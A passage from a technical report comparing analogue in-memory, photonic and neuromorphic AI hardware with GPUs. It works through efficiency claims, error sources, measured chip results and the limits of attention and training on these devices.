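4. Is the rival a current GPU or an old one?
5. Did someone measure the result on a working device, or does it come from a simulation?
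6. How large was the model?

Counting just the laser's energy use can make a large difference. PACE performs 4.21 trillion operations per joule excluding its laser and 2.38 trillion including it, so its efficiency falls from about 3 times an H100's peak rating to 1.7 times.

A new chip's claimed advantage can come entirely from the choice of chip it is compared with. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX v2* found that a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips had up to 65 times the performance of an H100 system at the same precision, and up to 100 times when the GB300s used 4 bits and the H100s used 8. A photonic processor described as "100 times better than an H100" might therefore be no better than GPUs already on sale.

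Buyers can already use existing tests to answer most of these questions for GPUs. Artificial Analysis's AA-AgentPerf benchmark gives every system the same agent workload and checks that no optimisation has lowered the quality of the answers. Its results include the number of agents a system can serve per megawatt at 20 tokens a second. Forkast reports 91,507 agents per megawatt for a rack of 72 GB300s, roughly 20 times the figure for the H200, and 3,551 for a server with eight AMD chips.

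ACCEL, an optical processor, has a reported efficiency of 74,800 trillion operations per joule. An H100 at its rated power performs 1.4 trillion, so ACCEL appears to be about 53,000 times as efficient. Hadia and colleagues list both figures in one table but warn against calculating such ratios.

| Question | ACCEL against the H100 |
|---|---|
| Same task and accuracy | Fails: an image task against a GPU's peak rate, with no task |
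| Same precision | Fails: equivalent operations against 16-bit arithmetic |
| Whole system | Partly passes: includes light source, memory and control circuits, but perhaps not the host computer or cooling |
| Current rival | Fails: the H100 dates from 2022 |
| Measured | Passes for time and energy, but the operation count is an equivalent |
| Model size | Fails: three classes of image |

Energy per image is a better basis for comparison. ACCEL takes 72 billionths of a second per image, which at its reported speed amounts to about 330 million equivalent operations, and uses about 4.4 billionths of a joule. If a small digital network could sort the same images equally well with a million operations, an H100 running at its rated efficiency would use about 0.7 millionths of a joule per image, or about 160 times as much as ACCEL. That would still be a large gain for a camera that has to sort images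 into three classes.

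## Analogue computing inside memory

An analogue in-memory chip doesn't use energy to fetch weights from separate memory, because the cells that store the weights also do the multiplying. Each cell works as an adjustable resistor whose conductance (the current it passes per volt) represents the weight.

### How a grid of resistors multiplies

The chip applies each input as a voltage. By Ohm's law, the current through a cell is the voltage times the conductance, or input times weight. The currents from cells that share an output wire add together on that wire, which gives the sum of the products.

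The earlier example used the weights (0.5, −1) and (2, 1) and the input (3, 2), which give correct outputs of −0.5 and 8. If one unit of input is 0.1 volts and one unit of weight is 10 microsiemens (µS), one unit of output is 1 microampere (µA). A conductance cannot be negative, so designers give each output two wires and subtract one current from the other.

| Output | Positive wire | Negative wire | Difference |
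|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.3 V × 5 µS = 1.5 µA | 0.2 V × 10 µS = 2 µA | −0.5 µA |
| Second | 0.3 V × 20 µS + 0.2 V × 10 µS = 8 µA | 0 | 8 µA |

A larger grid does more multiply-accumulates in the same step. *3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a chip built by IBM and Micron with grids of 512 by 256 weights. One grid completes 131,072 multiply-accumulates in 360 nanoseconds. The chip feeds in each 8-bit input in several steps, and either gives the more significant bits more time or counts them more heavily.

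Errors in the cells cause errors in the answer. If the cell on the first negative wire is at 9.5 µS instead of 10, the first output becomes 1.5 − 1.9 = −0.4 instead of −0.5. A 5% error in one cell causes a 20% error in the result because the chip subtracts two similar currents.

### Devices that can hold a weight

Phase-change memory uses heat to switch a small region of material between a disordered state that conducts poorly and a crystalline state that conducts well. Resistive memory (RRAM) changes a conducting filament between two electrodes. *Toward Software-Equivalent Accuracy on Transformer-Based Deep Neural Networks With Analog Memory Devices* describes both. Flash memory traps charge in a transistor, and the charge sets how much current the transistor passes.

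Other designs use capacitors. Some place them beside SRAM, the ordinary fast memory on digital chips, and add electric charges instead of currents. A gain cell stores a number as the voltage on a capacitor, and a transistor turns that voltage into a current. The rewriting figures in the table are rough and vary between designs.

| Memory | Precision and drift | Rewrites before wearing out | Manufacture |
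|---|---|---|---|
| Phase-change | A few bits; conductance falls over time | Millions or more | Extra layers on a CMOS chip |
| Resistive | A few bits; random variation | Thousands to billions | Few extra steps, according to developers |
| Flash | About 3 to 4 bits; charge leaks slowly | Thousands to 100,000 | Mature and dense, but needs high voltages |
| Capacitors beside SRAM | Precise sums; the stored bits don't drift | Practically unlimited | Ordinary CMOS, but bulky |
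| Gain cells | About 3 bits; fade within milliseconds to seconds | Very many | Ordinary CMOS, or newer oxide transistors |

The density at which a chip stores weights determines how much silicon a large model needs. Narayanan and colleagues report that a phase-change chip IBM presented in 2023 holds about 66,000 weights per square millimetre, while their own chip holds 4.8 million because it joins a logic chip to flash memory with many layers of cells. A model with 70 billion weights would need about 1,300 H100-sized chips at the phase-change chip's density and about 17 at the flash chip's.

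However, each grid can use only one of its layers at a time. The flash chip performs 0.58 trillion operations a second per square millimetre, about half the H100's 1.2 trillion at 16 bits. Silicon area is a rough guide to manufacturing cost, so the chip makes storage cheap but not yet arithmetic. Narayanan and colleagues expect to shrink the logic by removing circuits that only a prototype needs.

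### Errors and remedies

A cell rarely reaches its target conductance exactly, even after the chip reads it back and corrects it several times. Its conductance then fluctuates between readings, shifts with temperature and may drift over months. The wires have resistance, so cells far from the input receive a lower voltage. The data converters add rounding errors and cut off signals outside their fixed range.

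Engineers can reduce some of these errors in the hardware. Smaller grids lose less voltage along their wires. In phase-change cells, a conducting liner can carry current past the part that drifts, as in the compact cell that *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads* (2026) presents. Capacitors can add charges very precisely, but *IMC-CLINIC* (2026) notes that the converter reading the result still introduces noise. Calibration can correct an output that is always 3% too high, but not one that varies randomly.

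The main remedy for random errors is to train the model to tolerate them. *Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, 2025) describes IBM's method, which starts with a trained language model. The model generates text, and a copy learns to match its predictions on that text while the training program adds new random noise to the copy's weights on every pass. The noise is about 2% to 3% of the largest weight in each output channel. The program also trims extreme weights, which would otherwise force the rest into a small part of the conductance range. Gains levelled off at 20 billion training tokens, less than 1% of the number used to train the original models.

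Two models adapted in this way, Llama-3.2-1B and the larger Phi-3-mini, performed about as well as digital versions with 4-bit weights and 8-bit inputs. Ordinary training for low precision gave much less protection, because it prepares a model for a fixed pattern of rounding, not for errors that differ from chip to chip. These results come from simulations with noise modelled on real chips. Researchers had validated this adaptation on physical chips only with networks of fewer than 50 million weights.

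### Why training and attention are harder

For inference, a chip writes the weights once and then only reads them. Training also has to trace errors backwards through the network and rewrite the weights after every batch of text. A grid can do the multiplications for the backward step if the chip feeds signals in from the output side, but this adds a second set of analogue errors.

Adjusting the weights is more difficult. With 16 levels per cell, the smallest possible change is a fifteenth of the full range, but most training adjustments are far smaller. Cells also wear out. Training on 15 trillion tokens in batches of 16 million would take about 940,000 adjustments, more than flash can survive. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (Li, Wu and Chen, 2026) describes a method that saves up small adjustments until they are large enough to write. The method trains only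 a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, so it can adapt an existing model but not create one.

Even loading a trained model onto an analogue chip is slow compared with loading one onto a GPU, which can switch models in seconds. Natalino and colleagues point out that settings calculated on a digital computer may not match the physical device, and that tuning the device itself requires lengthy calibration.

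Attention, the part of a language model that relates each new token to earlier ones, requires frequent writes to memory even in inference. For every token, the model computes and stores two lists of numbers, called a key and a value, and later tokens have to be multiplied by all of them. The chip must write these keys and values as it runs, whereas the model's weights stay fixed. If a flash grid held the last 1,024 tokens and the model generated 100 tokens a second, the chip would overwrite each cell about every ten seconds. Cells good for 100,000 rewrites would last about 12 days.

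Designers can leave attention to digital circuits, as Büchel and colleagues assume, but this limits the gain. For LLaMA-3 70B with one conversation of 128,000 tokens, holding all the weights in analogue grids would cut the memory traffic for each new token from 183 gigabytes to 43, about a fourfold reduction. With 16 such conversations at once, traffic would fall only 1.2-fold, because the conversations already share each load of weights.

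*Analog in-memory computing attention mechanism for fast and energy-efficient large language models* (Leroux, Manea and colleagues, 2025) proposes computing attention in gain cells, which are quick to write and wear out very slowly. One grid of cells stores the keys and another stores the values. The first grid's output currents are turned into voltage pulses that feed the second grid, without being converted to digital numbers. To avoid that conversion, the design replaces the usual attention formula, which needs a sum over all the stored tokens, with one that treats each token separately.

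In simulations, a modified GPT-2 with 124 million weights averaged 41.8% on a set of language tests, against 43.0% for the public version. A larger model with 1.5 billion weights averaged 51.7%, against 55.1%. Digital models that Leroux and colleagues trained from scratch did slightly worse than the modified ones, so the gap may come from shorter training rather than the hardware.

In circuit simulations, attention ran 100 times as fast as on an H100 and was 70,000 times as energy-efficient. The energy ratio depends on comparing the circuits with a nearly idle GPU. The simulated circuits use about 73 billionths of a joule per token for one layer of the small GPT-2, so the ratio implies about 5 thousandths of a joule for the H100, close to what it would use at full rated power for the duration of the task. Based on Ho and colleagues' energy figures, fetching and multiplying the same numbers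 should take only about 0.13 thousandths of a joule. Compared with a busy GPU, the advantage would be under 2,000-fold, which is still very large, but it applies only to attention and has not been measured on a chip.

### Measured results

The analogue chips measured so far have run much smaller models. *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* (Ambrogio et al., 2023) describes IBM's tests of a chip that uses phase-change memory. The largest network IBM ran had 45 million weights, spread over more than 140 million memory cells on five chips. The chips had no digital processors of their own, so other hardware did the remaining calculations.

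The table uses the comparison by Narayanan and colleagues. Its efficiency figures cover the grids and their converters, not a complete computer.

| Chip | Task | Weights per chip | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Trillion operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOR flash, 2022 | Detecting body poses | 76 million | Not given | 5.2 |
| IBM phase-change speech chip, 2023 | Transcribing speech | 8.5 million | 0.9 | 20 |
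| IBM phase-change, 64 cores, 2023 | Sorting images into 10 classes | 4 million | 0.86 | 9.8 |
| Resistive memory, 2025 | Reading handwritten digits | 64,000 | 1.6 | 20.7 |
| IBM and Micron stacked flash, 2026 | Sorting images into 10 or 100 classes | 24 million | 0.43 or 3.23 | 4.2 |

The flash chip lost much more accuracy with 100 classes than with 10. When a model chooses among more similar answers, a smaller error can change its choice, and a language model chooses among tens of thousands of possible tokens.

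None of these chips has a clear lead over the best GPUs at full load. The review *Advanced Design for High-Performance and AI Chips* gives 12.4 trillion operations per joule for the best of the speech system's five chips. Nvidia's Rubin GPU is rated at about 7.6 trillion at 8 bits and 15 trillion at 4 bits. A digital design may gain a clear lead over GPUs before an analogue one does. The same comparison lists a fully digital 2026 chip that computes inside SRAM and reaches 63 trillion operations per joule at 8 bits, but it holds only 128,000 weights, and the figure excludes the energy for reloading them.

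Analogue chips have the greatest advantage when few users share a machine. With one user, an H100 is mostly idle and performs only about 0.005 trillion operations per joule at its rated power. The stacked-flash chip performs 4.2 trillion, almost 900 times as many. When 300 users share each load of weights, the H100 can reach 1.4 trillion, and the ratio falls to three. Sharing an analogue grid saves no energy, because every token needs its own pass. Analogue chips are therefore better suited to phones, robots and services that sell very fast answers to one user at a time than to the large shared systems that supply most AI computing.

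### Language models on analogue chips

A few groups have moved on to language models. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (2026) cites a demonstration of ALBERT, a small model that classifies text rather than writing it, on a 14-nanometre analogue chip. The largest models so far are in *Beyond Autoregression* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which used 16 flash-based chips for the multiplications by fixed weights and digital processors for everything else.

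Llama-3 8B's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 75% to 51% at the chips' noise level, which is equivalent to a typical error of 15% in each weight. Feng and colleagues estimate that the model can tolerate only about 3% noise before it loses 2% of its score. An ordinary language model cannot revise a token after generating it, so an early mistake affects everything that follows. They therefore tested LLaDA, a diffusion model, which starts with a blank answer and fills in the tokens with the highest predicted probability first. Its score fell from 70% to 63%. Doubling the number of steps reduced the loss to 3 points but also doubled the time and energy used.

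Feng and colleagues combine measurement and simulation in this experiment by applying a noise model fitted to measured chip errors. They warn that their deployment diagram is not evidence that a complete model runs on the chips. The energy figure for LLaDA, 1.59 joules per answer, is also too low to cover the whole model. Passing a 100-token answer through 8 billion weights 256 times takes about 4 × 10^14 operations. Doing this with 1.59 joules would require about 260 trillion operations per joule, roughly 20 times the best figure for IBM's speech system.

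### Solving equations instead of multiplying

A grid of resistors can also find the input that would produce a given output when multiplied by the weights. Amplifiers feed the output back and adjust the voltages until the currents balance, and the chip then reads out the answer.

Imprecision was long the main obstacle, but repeated correction can reduce it. To solve 3x = 10, an imprecise solver might return 3.3. Three times 3.3 is 9.9, so 0.1 is left over, and solving 3x = 0.1 adds about 0.033. In October 2025 a Peking University team published a method that cut the error from about one part in a hundred to one in ten million, according to *Китай представил чип, способный обойти GPU в сотни раз по эффективности* (2026). VTC News' *Chip analog Trung Quốc xử lý nhanh gấp 12 lần chip số* reports the team's claim that such chips could be up to 1,000 times as fast as an H100 at basic operations.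 The team reported that a later chip, which breaks large tables of ratings into simpler ones as recommendation systems do, was 12 times as fast and over 200 times as energy-efficient as advanced digital processors.

The Chinese company Anatrix has since put equation solving on a chip, the AX100, which finished its design stage in October 2026. In the company's tests, the chip solved an equation in under 100 nanoseconds, according to Global Times' *Chinese firm unveils world's first fully integrated analog chip*. The "world's first" claim is doubtful because researchers in Milan had presented an integrated solver with two 64 by 64 grids in January, according to Cronaca Milano's *Un chip "intelligente" che riduce consumi e tempi di calcolo* (2026).

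Language models mostly multiply matrices and rarely solve equations, so a thousandfold gain in solving equations would do little for inference. It could matter for training, since some training methods solve a matrix equation to choose better weight adjustments. Anatrix reports that its method cut the computation needed to update the weights by 92% in one model and 56% in another, though updating the weights is only one part of the computation in training.

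### Products, and a test for large models

Companies are aiming their first products at small devices. The American start-up TetraMem announced in May 2026 that its first 22-nanometre resistive-memory chips worked, and it planned to ship samples in the second half of the year. Evertiq's *TetraMem announces 22nm RRAM analog IMC SoC milestone* (2026) lists audio processing, wearable devices and always-on sensors as the intended uses. The AI models for these uses are small, rarely change and serve one user, so they avoid most of the problems above.

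A useful next milestone would be a language model of one to eight billion weights with every fixed weight stored in real analogue cells. It would show whether the noise tolerance that Büchel and colleagues found in simulation holds on hardware. Serving a large model requires far more analogue cells, since 70 billion weights is about 1,500 times the size of the network on IBM's five speech chips.

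A convincing demonstration at that size would keep the model's accuracy on long reasoning tasks within about one percentage point of its 4-bit digital version's. That accuracy would have to last for weeks without rewriting the cells and hold across several sets of chips without retraining the model for each set. The developer should also compare energy and hardware cost per token with those of a current GPU rack, in a test that includes attention and has many users holding long conversations.

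## Computing with light

A photonic processor does the same calculation as a grid of resistors, but uses the brightness of light instead of electric current. Dimming a beam multiplies its brightness by a fraction, and collecting several beams on one detector adds their brightnesses together.

### How light multiplies and adds

A modulator lets through an adjustable fraction of a beam. If the incoming brightness represents an input and the fraction a weight, the outgoing brightness represents their product. A detector produces a current proportional to the total light that falls on it, so it adds the products.

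In the earlier example, the input was (3, 2) and the weights were (0.5, −1) and (2, 1). The inputs become beams of 3 and 2 milliwatts, with a copy of each beam for each output. A modulator cannot amplify light, so the designer halves all the weights so that none exceeds 1. Brightness, like conductance, cannot be negative, so light for negative weights goes to a separate detector. For the first output, the positive detector receives 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 milliwatts and the negative one receives 0.5 × 2 = 1 milliwatt. Doubling the difference, −0.25, to undo the halving gives −0.5. For the second output, the positive detector receives 1 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4 milliwatts, which doubles to 8.

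An interferometer can serve as the modulator. It splits a beam in two, delays one half slightly and recombines them. If the crests of the two waves coincide, all the light leaves by one exit, and if crests meet troughs, it all leaves by the other. In general, the first exit gets a fraction cos²(φ/2) of the light, where φ is the delay expressed as an angle, with 360° equal to one wavelength. A delay of 90° sends half the light to the first exit, and 120° sends a quarter.

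Interference can also multiply two beams directly. If waves of height a and b overlap, the brightness is proportional to (a + b)² at one exit and (a − b)² at the other. Subtracting the second from the first gives a result proportional to ab, including its sign. Both numbers can change at every step, as attention requires.

Light has an advantage over longer distances because the delay in a waveguide, an on-chip channel for light, grows only in proportion to its length, while the delay in a long, thin wire grows faster than its length. Many beams of different colours can also share one waveguide. The signals themselves travel at 0.3 to 0.5 times the speed of light, much like signals in a good electrical line, according to *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (Zhu, Ning and colleagues, 2026).

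### Three designs and what limits their size

An interferometer mesh is a grid of interferometers on a chip. Each interferometer mixes two neighbouring beams, and the whole mesh multiplies the inputs by a matrix. The number of interferometers grows with the square of the number of inputs. Ryan Hamerly, a photonics researcher quoted by I-Connect007, put the limit at about 100 inputs, because no more components would fit on the chip.

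Loss of light also limits the size of a mesh. In the model that Zhu and colleagues use, the laser power needed rises tenfold for every 10 decibels of light lost. If each interferometer loses 0.1 decibels, a beam that crosses 64 of them needs about 4 times the laser power of a lossless beam, and one that crosses 256 needs about 360 times as much.

Ring resonators take up less space. Each is a tiny loop of waveguide that dims one colour and lets the others pass. Each input has its own colour, and all the colours travel down one waveguide past a row of rings to a detector, which adds the remaining light. The number of colours that fit without overlapping limits the number of inputs. Liu, Hua and colleagues (2026) note in *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* that heat shifts the colour a ring responds to, so each ring needs constant correction.

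Free-space designs send light through lenses instead of waveguides. A row of small lamps provides the inputs, and each lamp illuminates one row of pixels on a spatial light modulator, a display whose pixels dim the light by set amounts. Lenses then gather the light from each column of pixels onto a detector. Available displays have about 4 million pixels, enough for a 2,000 by 2,000 table of weights. Larger tables need several displays, with all the lenses and detectors aligned. The pixels also change slowly compared with electronic memory.

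### Why larger arrays should use less energy

Photons reach a detector at random moments. If 10,000 arrive on average, the count typically varies by √10,000 = 100, or 1%, which physicists call shot noise. Halving the relative error takes four times as much light. The total light needed for a given precision does not depend on how many products the detector adds, so with d products per output, each product needs only 1/d of that light.

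A photon of the infrared light used in telecommunications carries about 1.3 × 10^-19 joules. An output with 1% error needs at least 10,000 photons, or about 1.3 × 10^-15 joules. If the output combines 100 inputs, the minimum is 1.3 × 10^-17 joules per multiply-accumulate. With 10,000 inputs, the minimum falls to one photon per multiply-accumulate, about ten million times less energy than the 1.4 picojoules an H100 uses.

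Almost all the energy goes elsewhere, however. Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Optical Transformers*, give a formula for multiplying n tokens, each a list of d numbers, by a table of d by k weights:

energy = (nd + dk) × E_load + nk × E_detect + ndk × E_optical

E_load is the electrical energy to fetch a number and put it on the light, E_detect the energy to read out a result, and E_optical the light energy per multiply-accumulate. If the weights stay in place, the cost of loading them spreads over so many tokens that it disappears. Dividing the rest by the ndk multiply-accumulates gives:

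energy per multiply-accumulate = E_load/k + E_detect/d + E_optical

Anderson and colleagues consider about 1 picojoule per bit achievable for memory access and conversion, or 8 picojoules for each 8-bit number. At that rate, loading the inputs and detecting the outputs takes 0.0016 picojoules per multiply-accumulate in an array with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs, but 0.25 picojoules in one with 64 of each. Nvidia's Rubin GPU uses about 0.25 picojoules for the whole operation at its rated 8-bit speed, so the smaller array would have no energy advantage even if its light used no energy.

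Anderson and colleagues also tested whether a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, could tolerate optical errors. They ran sample calculations from a small model similar to GPT-2 on a spatial light modulator. The device was too small and slow to run the full model, so they measured its errors and simulated the model with them. At the measured error levels, the simulated model predicted text almost as well as it did without errors. In separate simulations with only shot noise, the light needed per multiply-accumulate fell almost in proportion to 1/d, as the theory predicts, for widths d from 192 to 1,536.

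From these results they estimated that optical hardware would use about 140 times less energy than Nvidia's A100 to run a language model with 530 billion weights, and 8,500 times less for a hypothetical model with 4 quadrillion. They put the A100's energy use at 0.3 picojoules per multiply-accumulate. They expect an advantage of several orders of magnitude to remain even if the optical hardware takes ten years to develop. But at the rate they cite, digital hardware becomes ten times more efficient every seven years, or about 27 times in ten. That would cut the optical advantage to about 5 times for the smaller model and 300 times for the larger one, although optical hardware would also gain from better memory and converters.

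The estimate also assumes that the machine is heavily used. Anderson and colleagues allow 5.6 microwatts to hold each weight in place, so 70 billion weights would draw about 390 kilowatts even when the machine is idle. If each weight were used every 0.1 nanoseconds, as planned, the machine would process 10 billion tokens a second, and holding the weights would add only 0.0006 picojoules per multiply-accumulate. At 10 million tokens a second, which would still take some 1,400 H100s running at full speed, it would add 0.56 picojoules, twice Rubin's total. The operator could instead load parts of the model in turn onto a smaller machine, but this would mean longer waits and repeated loading. Weights made of phase-change material need almost no holding power, but they are slow to switch and wear out.

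### Obstacles outside the multiplication

Beams of light normally pass through each other unchanged. That lets many beams share a waveguide, but makes it hard for one beam to control another. Most photonic processors therefore use electronics for the nonlinear rule between layers, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. They convert the results to digital form and then back into light for the next layer.

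There is also no practical optical memory, so results have to be stored electronically. This affects attention most, because both of the matrices being multiplied change and the machine must load both. Anderson and colleagues estimate that attention uses a large share of the energy but accounts for a small share of the arithmetic.

Optical components are also large. Lightmatter, an American start-up, makes a processor with arrays of 128 by 128 weights, and each array measures 14 by 24.96 millimetres (Dumé, 2025, *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers*). This is 47 weights per square millimetre, including the analogue circuits that drive them. IBM and Micron's stacked-flash chip holds 4.8 million per square millimetre. Photonic chips partly compensate by reusing each component hundreds of millions of times a second, but Lightmatter's arrays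 still perform only about a twenty-fifth as many operations per square millimetre as an H100.

### The processors of 2025

Processors from Lightmatter and Lightelligence (known in China as Xizhi) appeared in the same issue of *Nature* in April 2025. Lightmatter's processor has four arrays and six chips in one package. The company's *A New Kind of Computer* lists 50 billion transistors and about a million photonic components, but another company page, *Building What Comes Next*, lists "200K+" photonic components.

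The processor ran standard networks for classifying images, judging film reviews and playing Atari games, and it generated text with a very small language model trained on Shakespeare. Liu and colleagues, who work for Lightelligence, report that it reached 97.8% of the accuracy of 32-bit digital arithmetic on a test with ten classes of image, without retraining. If the digital version got 95% right, the photonic one would get about 93%.

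To keep that accuracy, Lightmatter gives each block of numbers a shared scale, set by the largest number in the block. The chip also amplifies each sum before converting it and scales the result back down afterwards. This reduces rounding error but can cut off unusually large sums. Control circuits keep every photonic component stable as the temperature changes.

At full speed the processor performs 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second on 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of optical power, or 0.82 trillion operations per joule. An H100 performs 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule. The best GPUs of 2025 performed about 4.5 trillion at 8 bits, according to a figure in Microsoft's paper discussed below, which implies about 2.3 trillion at 16 bits. The photonic processor was therefore about a third as efficient as the best GPUs of its time. Better lasers would hardly change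 this, since light accounts for only 2% of the power.

Lightelligence's processor, PACE, searches for good solutions to a different kind of problem, called an Ising problem, in which many two-way choices affect each other, as in some logistics planning. Each input beam is either on or off. The chip multiplies the inputs by its weights, compares each result with a threshold, and feeds the new pattern of on and off back in until the pattern settles. Hua, Divita and colleagues (2025) report in *An integrated large-scale photonic accelerator with ultralow latency* that PACE has 64 by 64 weights and more than 16,000 photonic components, and can run at 1 gigahertz with a delay of 3 nanoseconds per cycle. Dumé reports a solution in 5 nanoseconds, 500 times as fast as the best GPU systems.

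PACE performs 2.38 trillion operations per joule, including the laser's energy, which is about half the 8-bit efficiency of a 2025 GPU. At its speed of 8.2 trillion operations a second, it would use only 3.4 watts, a figure that almost certainly excludes the host computer. The tests also used one-bit inputs, so the operations are simpler than 8-bit multiplications. However, Lightelligence released PACE in 2021, when GPUs were much less efficient. A reviewer quoted in Lightelligence's *Nature Publishes Xizhi Technology's Optoelectronic Hybrid Computing Achievement* (2026) praised the paper for measuring a complete system, while others extrapolate from small demonstrations.

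Microsoft's machine uses free-space optics. *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization*, by Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, describes a prototype with 16 small lamps, 16 detectors and 256 weights. Analogue electronics apply the nonlinear function and send the signal through again every 20 nanoseconds, without converting it to digital form. The machine suits equilibrium models, which apply one layer repeatedly until the output stops changing. Repetition also reduces the effect of noise, because each pass pulls the signal back towards the same answer.

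The prototype classified handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and its classifications matched those of its digital simulation on 99.8% of images. It also reconstructed a line of a medical test image and found the best way to settle 46 financial transactions between 37 parties. It takes about 180 nanoseconds to reach a stable state, but the electronics then sample the output for another 6,400 nanoseconds.

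Digital hardware did most of the arithmetic for the images. It reduced each one from 784 numbers to 16, which takes 12,544 multiply-accumulates, while the optical part did about 2,300 (256 on each of about nine passes). The prototype therefore fails the test requiring non-digital devices to perform more than half of the multiply-accumulates.

| Machine | Weights held | Trillion operations a second | Power | Trillion operations per joule |
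|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter | 65,536 | 65.5 | 80 W | 0.82 (16 bits) |
| PACE | 4,096 | 8.2 | 3.4 W, implied | 2.4 (1-bit inputs) |
| Microsoft prototype | 256 | 0.026, without readout | – | – |
| Microsoft's proposed machine | 100 million | 400,000 | 800 W, estimated | 500, estimated (8 bits) |
| GPU of 2025 | – | – | – | 4.5 (8 bits) |

The "hundredfold" gain reported in the news about Microsoft's computer is for the proposed machine. That machine would hold about 390,000 times as many weights as the prototype and complete a pass every 0.5 nanoseconds instead of every 20 nanoseconds. Kalinin and colleagues argue that makers of displays and lamps already produce the parts in volume, but they acknowledge that shrinking the optics into modules of about 4 centimetres is a challenge.

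### Results from 2026

*General-Purpose Photonic Computing Primitive for Contemporary Artificial Intelligence* (Ning, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes the most versatile new chip. Each cell multiplies two lists of four numbers, positive or negative, and both lists can change at every step. The cell applies the sum and the difference of the numbers as voltages and subtracts the resulting brightnesses, using the same algebra as for two overlapping waves. The team used the chip for image classification, medical images and content generation with a Transformer. In a test on image filters, the typical error was just under 2%.

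The chip sets its delays with small heaters and ran at 12,500 steps a second. Ning and colleagues project that a faster and larger version would perform 9.52 trillion operations per joule with fixed weights, and 4.6 trillion when both lists change, as they do in attention. Rubin is rated at 7.6 trillion operations per joule at 8 bits, so even the projected version would be only a little more efficient than Rubin with fixed weights, and less efficient for attention.

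Other groups have improved the engineering without making the arrays much larger. Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues (2026), in *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor*, put a photonic processor with nine inputs and three outputs in a standard rack unit and connected it to PyTorch, the software most AI researchers use. *LightIN* (2026), a reprogrammable photonic chip, multiplies 4 by 4 matrices with 6.22 bits of precision. It uses 1.875 picojoules per multiply-accumulate, a little more than an H100 uses at 16 bits.

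Lightelligence's *PACE 2* describes a card, released in 2025, with a 128 by 128 array and 8-bit output. The card fits into an ordinary server, and Lightelligence says it responds faster than commercial GPUs in certain algorithms. Anderson and colleagues thought a hundredfold saving over the A100 would require an array of about 10,000 by 10,000, which would hold some 6,000 times as many weights as the card's array. Lightmatter's team believes its design could reach 512 by 512 on one chip.

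### Light between digital chips

Optical links between chips use many of the same parts as photonic processors, but they can tolerate small errors in brightness. A modulator switches a beam on and off to send digital bits, and the receiver only has to tell light from dark. In a photonic processor, the same errors change the answer. Electrical links lose more of the signal as speed and distance increase, and Chen, Cong and colleagues (2026) report in *AI+HW 2035* that moving data now takes more energy than computing with it.

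Google already uses optical links between blocks of TPUs, and start-ups want to bring these links closer to the processor. In 2025 Lightmatter announced the Passage M1000, a layer that sits under the chips in a package and carries 114 trillion bits a second, according to Patel and Singh. That is about 14 trillion bytes a second, four times the rate at which an H100 reads its own memory. Celestial AI is developing optical connections between processors and memory. Ayar Labs, which has backing from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, wants to replace the electrical circuits that send data off a chip. These announcements do not show how many optical links customers have installed.

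Investors valued Lightmatter at $4.4 billion in October 2025, but its recent products are mostly optical links between chips. Lightmatter describes its photonic processor as a look at "what may come tomorrow" and says that today's problem is connecting millions of chips. It has run the widest range of standard networks on a photonic chip, yet it evidently sees a better market in connecting GPUs than in replacing them.

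Faster links affect a forecast of training compute mainly through utilisation. Utilisation was about 40% for Llama 3.1 405B, so perfect links could have made that run at most 2.5 times as fast, equal to about seven months of growth in training compute at the present rate. The real gain would be smaller, because chips also sit idle for other reasons. As runs spread over more chips, better links may only keep utilisation from falling. Past growth already includes earlier improvements in networking, so extending the trend and then adding a bonus for optical links may count the gains from better networking twice.

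Links could matter more for inference. Reading the 140 gigabytes of weights in LLaMA-3 70B at an H100's memory speed takes 42 milliseconds per token. If 32 chips each read a share, the reading takes 1.3 milliseconds, and the time they spend exchanging results becomes important. Faster links would let a service answer more quickly or use more chips per model without changing how many operations per second its chips can perform, so a forecast that counts only operations would leave out this gain.

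Better optical links also make GPUs harder to beat, but they give manufacturers of lasers, modulators and optical packaging a market before photonic processors are competitive, as hearing aids and radios did for transistor manufacturers. Making parts for this market should lower costs and improve reliability. However, manufacturers will get little practice in controlling brightness to one part in 200 from links that only switch light on and off.

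## Neuromorphic chips

Neuromorphic chips, which take ideas from the brain, are designed to avoid most multiplications, while analogue and photonic processors are designed to use less energy for each one. A nerve cell is silent most of the time and sends a brief pulse, called a spike, only when its inputs have built up enough. A chip that worked this way would use energy mainly when spikes arrived.

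The usual model of such a cell is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It stores one number, V, which stands for the voltage across the cell's membrane. At each time step some of V leaks away and incoming spikes add to the rest:

V(t) = λ × V(t − 1) + Σ wᵢ × sᵢ(t)

Here λ is the fraction of V that remains after each step, wᵢ is the weight of input i, and sᵢ is 1 if that input spikes and 0 if it doesn't. When V reaches a threshold θ, the neuron sends a spike and subtracts θ from V. Suppose λ is 0.5, θ is 1, and the neuron has two inputs, A with weight 0.6 and B with weight 0.5.

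| Step | Spikes arriving | Left from last step | Added | V | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Silent |
| 2 | None | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | Silent |
| 3 | A and B | 0.15 | 1.1 | 1.25 | Spike; V falls to 0.25 |
| 4 | B | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.625 | Silent |

Because each input is 0 or 1, the neuron either adds that input's weight or does nothing, so it never has to multiply. In step 2 the chip fetches no weights, though a digital chip still has to read V, shrink it and write it back.

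### Mostly digital silicon

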